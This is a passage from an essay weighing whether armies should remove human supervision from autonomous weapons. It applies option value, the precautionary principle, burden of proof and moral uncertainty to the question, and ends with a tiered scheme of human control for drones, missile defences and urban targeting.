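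For the weapon, the minister counts deaths, so lower is better. Choosing now leads to 22 expected deaths, and choosing after learning the truth would lead to 12, not counting any from the trial itself. The option value is therefore 10 lives, and a perfect trial is worth running if it adds fewer than 10 expected deaths.

Option value is larger when a mistake is hard to reverse. Suppose the army removes supervision now, with a 10 per cent chance that the weapon is unreliable. If the weapon is unreliable and the army would notice and restore supervision within a month, about 8 extra people would die. Learning beforehand whether the weapon is reliable would then save less than one life on average, so a trial that led to 5 deaths would not be worth running. The same knowledge would save 10 lives on average if restoring supervision took a year, and 50 if it took five years.

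An army that removed supervision would probably find it hard to restore quickly. It may have disbanded its crews and bought munitions without radios, and its rivals may have removed their own supervisors in response. It may also fail to notice problems, since a munition without a radio can't send back a record of what it hit.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that time makes every loss irreversible in a sense, and he distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. Every death in the example is a loss of something unique, whichever choice causes it. Option value is about flexibility, which a country also loses if it is conquered while waiting for test results.

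Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything. The OECD lists three conditions for waiting to have option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information. A five-year pause could be worth a great deal if armies used it to test weapons against people trying to fool them, but it would be worth almost nothing if diplomats only repeated their positions.

### The precautionary argument

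People who want to keep supervision often appeal to precaution instead of calculating. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon that nobody can stop might cause serious and irreversible harm, such as a massacre or an accidental war.
2. Nobody has shown that it will not.
3. If an activity threatens such harm, those who want it must first prove that it is safe.
4. Armies should therefore keep supervision until they have that proof.

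The requirement to prove safety comes from environmental policy, where it has weaker and stronger versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

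Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who holds back a new medicine for more tests protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. If the weapon in the example is reliable, each year of delay leads to 20 more deaths. Nobody can prove that keeping supervision is safe either, so the strong version would forbid that too.

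Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A family killed by an unsupervised drone may make news worldwide, while a soldier who dies because an interceptor waited for approval will probably go unnoticed among the other casualties.

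This objection defeats the argument as stated, because the argument's third premise is the strong rule, but it leaves room for milder forms of precaution, which Sunstein accepts. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A minister might similarly keep supervision when the chance of reliability is 84 per cent, even though removing supervision would save nearly one life a year on average.

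Sunstein's later *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. It also argues that when a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. This advice is more useful than a demand for proof. For the minister, it means keeping supervision while paying for trials. It also means being much more cautious about armed boats that face another nuclear power's fleet than about a munition over an empty desert, because a mistake by the boats could start a war.

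### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side has proved its case. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (Zając, 2024) divides this burden between the two sides. Those who want to use a particular weapon must show, through rigorous tests in realistic conditions, that it can comply with the law of war. The law already balances military needs against humanitarian ones, so an army cannot cite military need again to justify using a weapon that fails.

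However, Zając thinks the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply is easy to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Zając's example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where only military aircraft are present and their crews can surrender only by bailing out.

For all other objections, Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking their people to accept more danger. The reasons for a ban should therefore be as widely accepted as the right to self-defence, and should apply to other weapons too. Zając finds that the arguments from dignity fail this test. Worries about nuclear stability do better, but would justify banning only some autonomous weapons.

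This reasoning assumes that the weapons would bring a large military advantage, at least as large as the one drones brought. Evidence from Ukraine supports this assumption for automatic steering, but much less clearly for automatic choice of targets. A government that appeals to its duty to protect its citizens should have to show that removing supervision would protect them.

A state that removes human supervision from its weapons puts enemy civilians at risk as well as its own citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Enemy civilians get no such advantage. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out nearly every weapon, but it is a good reason to demand stronger evidence when the people at risk gain nothing.

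A practical reason to put most of the burden of proof on armies and manufacturers is that they have the test results and strike records. If critics had to prove that a weapon was unreliable, an army could win the argument by keeping its records secret. But supporters of a permanent ban should have to show why no future evidence could justify lifting it. Rejecting a ban does not settle whether to use the weapons. The philosopher who argues on the Blog of the APA against a ban does not claim that using them would be right, all things considered.

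The standard of proof should be lower than certainty. In the example it is five in six, and it would change with the number of lives at stake. A government also needs to limit the risk of a whole campaign, because a limit on each strike is not enough by itself. Suppose it allows any launch with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly killing a civilian. A commander could launch 1,000 munitions one at a time, each just within the limit. Launching them all with one order would break the limit, because the chance of at least one wrongful killing would be about 63 per cent if the errors were independent, even though the danger to civilians would be the same. Philosophers have found the same difficulty with any fixed limit on the risk of doing something forbidden.

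### Half believing the dignity objection

So far the minister has counted only deaths. But he or she may also half believe that it is wrong to let a machine select a person to kill, even if it never makes a mistake, and another trial would not settle that doubt.

Some philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what people ought to do depends on which basic moral principles are true, even if they are unsure which those are. This is little help to a minister who is unsure. A proposal called "My Favorite Theory" would have the minister follow whichever moral view seemed most likely to be true. It gives no answer to someone who finds two views equally likely, and someone 51 per cent sure that dignity is irrelevant would have to ignore the 49 per cent chance that it matters.

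A third approach treats moral doubt like doubt about facts and weighs each moral view by how likely it seems. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose the weapon is certainly reliable, so that removing supervision saves 20 lives a year, and suppose it would select 400 enemy soldiers a year. Let d be the wrong done by having a machine select one of them, in addition to the death itself, measured in lives. A minister who half believes the objection would calculate:

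moral cost of removing supervision = 0.5 × 400 × d = 200d

This outweighs the 20 lives if d is more than a tenth of a life. So the minister should keep supervision if d is half a life and remove it if d is a hundredth of a life.

But nobody knows what d is, or whether it exists. People who count only lives would set it at zero. People who accept the dignity objection may deny that a number of lives can measure the wrong. Neither view includes a rate for converting its scale into the other's, and there is no neutral scale on which to compare them. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks this problem can't be solved.

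The calculation can also give far too much weight to extreme views, the problem called "fanaticism" in Baker's title. If a minister saw a 1 per cent chance that each machine-selected killing was as bad as 1,000 deaths, the minister would have to count 4,000 lives against the weapon every year, which would outweigh every other consideration.

Surveys cannot supply the missing rate. The *Algorithmic Aversion?* experiment suggests that many Americans care more about a weapon's accuracy than about dignity, but they could be wrong, and their answers may depend on the scenario. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that most such experiments have surveyed only Americans, often about terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

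MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, notes that several philosophers expect moral uncertainty to yield robust lessons for some practical questions. It yields one here. If a supervised attack would save as many lives as an unsupervised one, a minister who finds the dignity objection even slightly plausible has a reason to keep the supervisor, and doesn't need to decide how many lives dignity is worth. This is usually the case when a crew is watching a parked vehicle over a good link. When supervision would lead to more deaths, no formula can replace the minister's judgment, and the minister should say openly how many lives he or she is prepared to lose to keep the supervisor.

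### A strict default with exceptions

Decision-makers can choose different policies for different weapons and places. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, reject three uniform policies. Letting a weapon act alone within a set area and time may work for targets that planners already know about, but it works badly for targets that turn up during the mission, or for a munition like Israel's Harpy, which can search for hours while civilians enter the area. Forbidding all autonomy would outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Relying everywhere on a supervisor with a veto would leave people nominally in charge of weapons too fast for them to control.

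The alternative uses five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, a person chooses among targets that software suggests. At level 3, a person approves the attack. At level 4, a person supervises it, and at level 5, the weapon attacks without supervision.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose levels 1 and 2 as the default for all weapons and rule out level 5 entirely. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on the weapon's mission, targets, surroundings and capabilities. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Level 4 could be enough for defending sites and vehicles with people in them. A weapon that loiters, learns or works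 in a swarm needs more control because its behaviour is harder to predict.

This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control, and it covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that states must agree on the exceptions. If that required consensus, as in the CCW, one government could block an exception that everyone else considered harmless. No navy would switch off its missile defences during negotiations, so a treaty would have to include the obvious exceptions from the start. A single government could also adopt the same default for its own forces without waiting for a treaty.

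A ship's missile defence qualifies for level 4 because it protects a crewed ship and missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Even a veto may come too late, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that people may be unable to follow some of these engagements. They suggest displays that use colour, for instance, to show how closely an approaching object resembles a known missile. The supervisor's most useful decision may be an earlier one, to switch automatic fire on or to turn it off because an airliner is approaching.

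A drone jammed over a trench line is a harder case. If the pilot had already chosen a bunker when the link failed, the drone can finish the attack at level 1, because a person selected the target. If the pilot had not chosen a target, the drone would be searching for one by itself, at level 5. The soldiers below may be wounded or trying to surrender, and some may be from the drone's own side. Under the strict default, the drone must then break off and return, land or destroy itself.

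People could die because of that rule. If enemy infantry were about to overrun a trench, a drone that attacked by itself might save several of the defenders, and a commander who counted only expected deaths might reasonably allow the attack. The strict default would forbid it however good the odds were. A government that adopts this default should therefore spend heavily on fibre-optic drones and better links, so that crews rarely face the choice. States could also consider a narrow exception, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject, for a drone that attacks only tanks, in a small area that somebody has just checked, and for no more than a few minutes. The case for this exception would depend on the lives it saved and on the results of trials against decoys and jamming. The dignity objection would still apply, because a drone that attacks a tank can kill the crew inside.

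For a drone hunting people in a city, the minister should keep the default of level 1 or 2, whichever of these methods is used. Fighters are a small share of the people there, so even accurate software would select many civilians. The chance that the weapon is reliable enough is far below five in six, and a live trial to find out would endanger the people it is supposed to protect. Supervision is also less of a disadvantage here, because the operator can often wait and look again. If the link fails, the drone should not attack.
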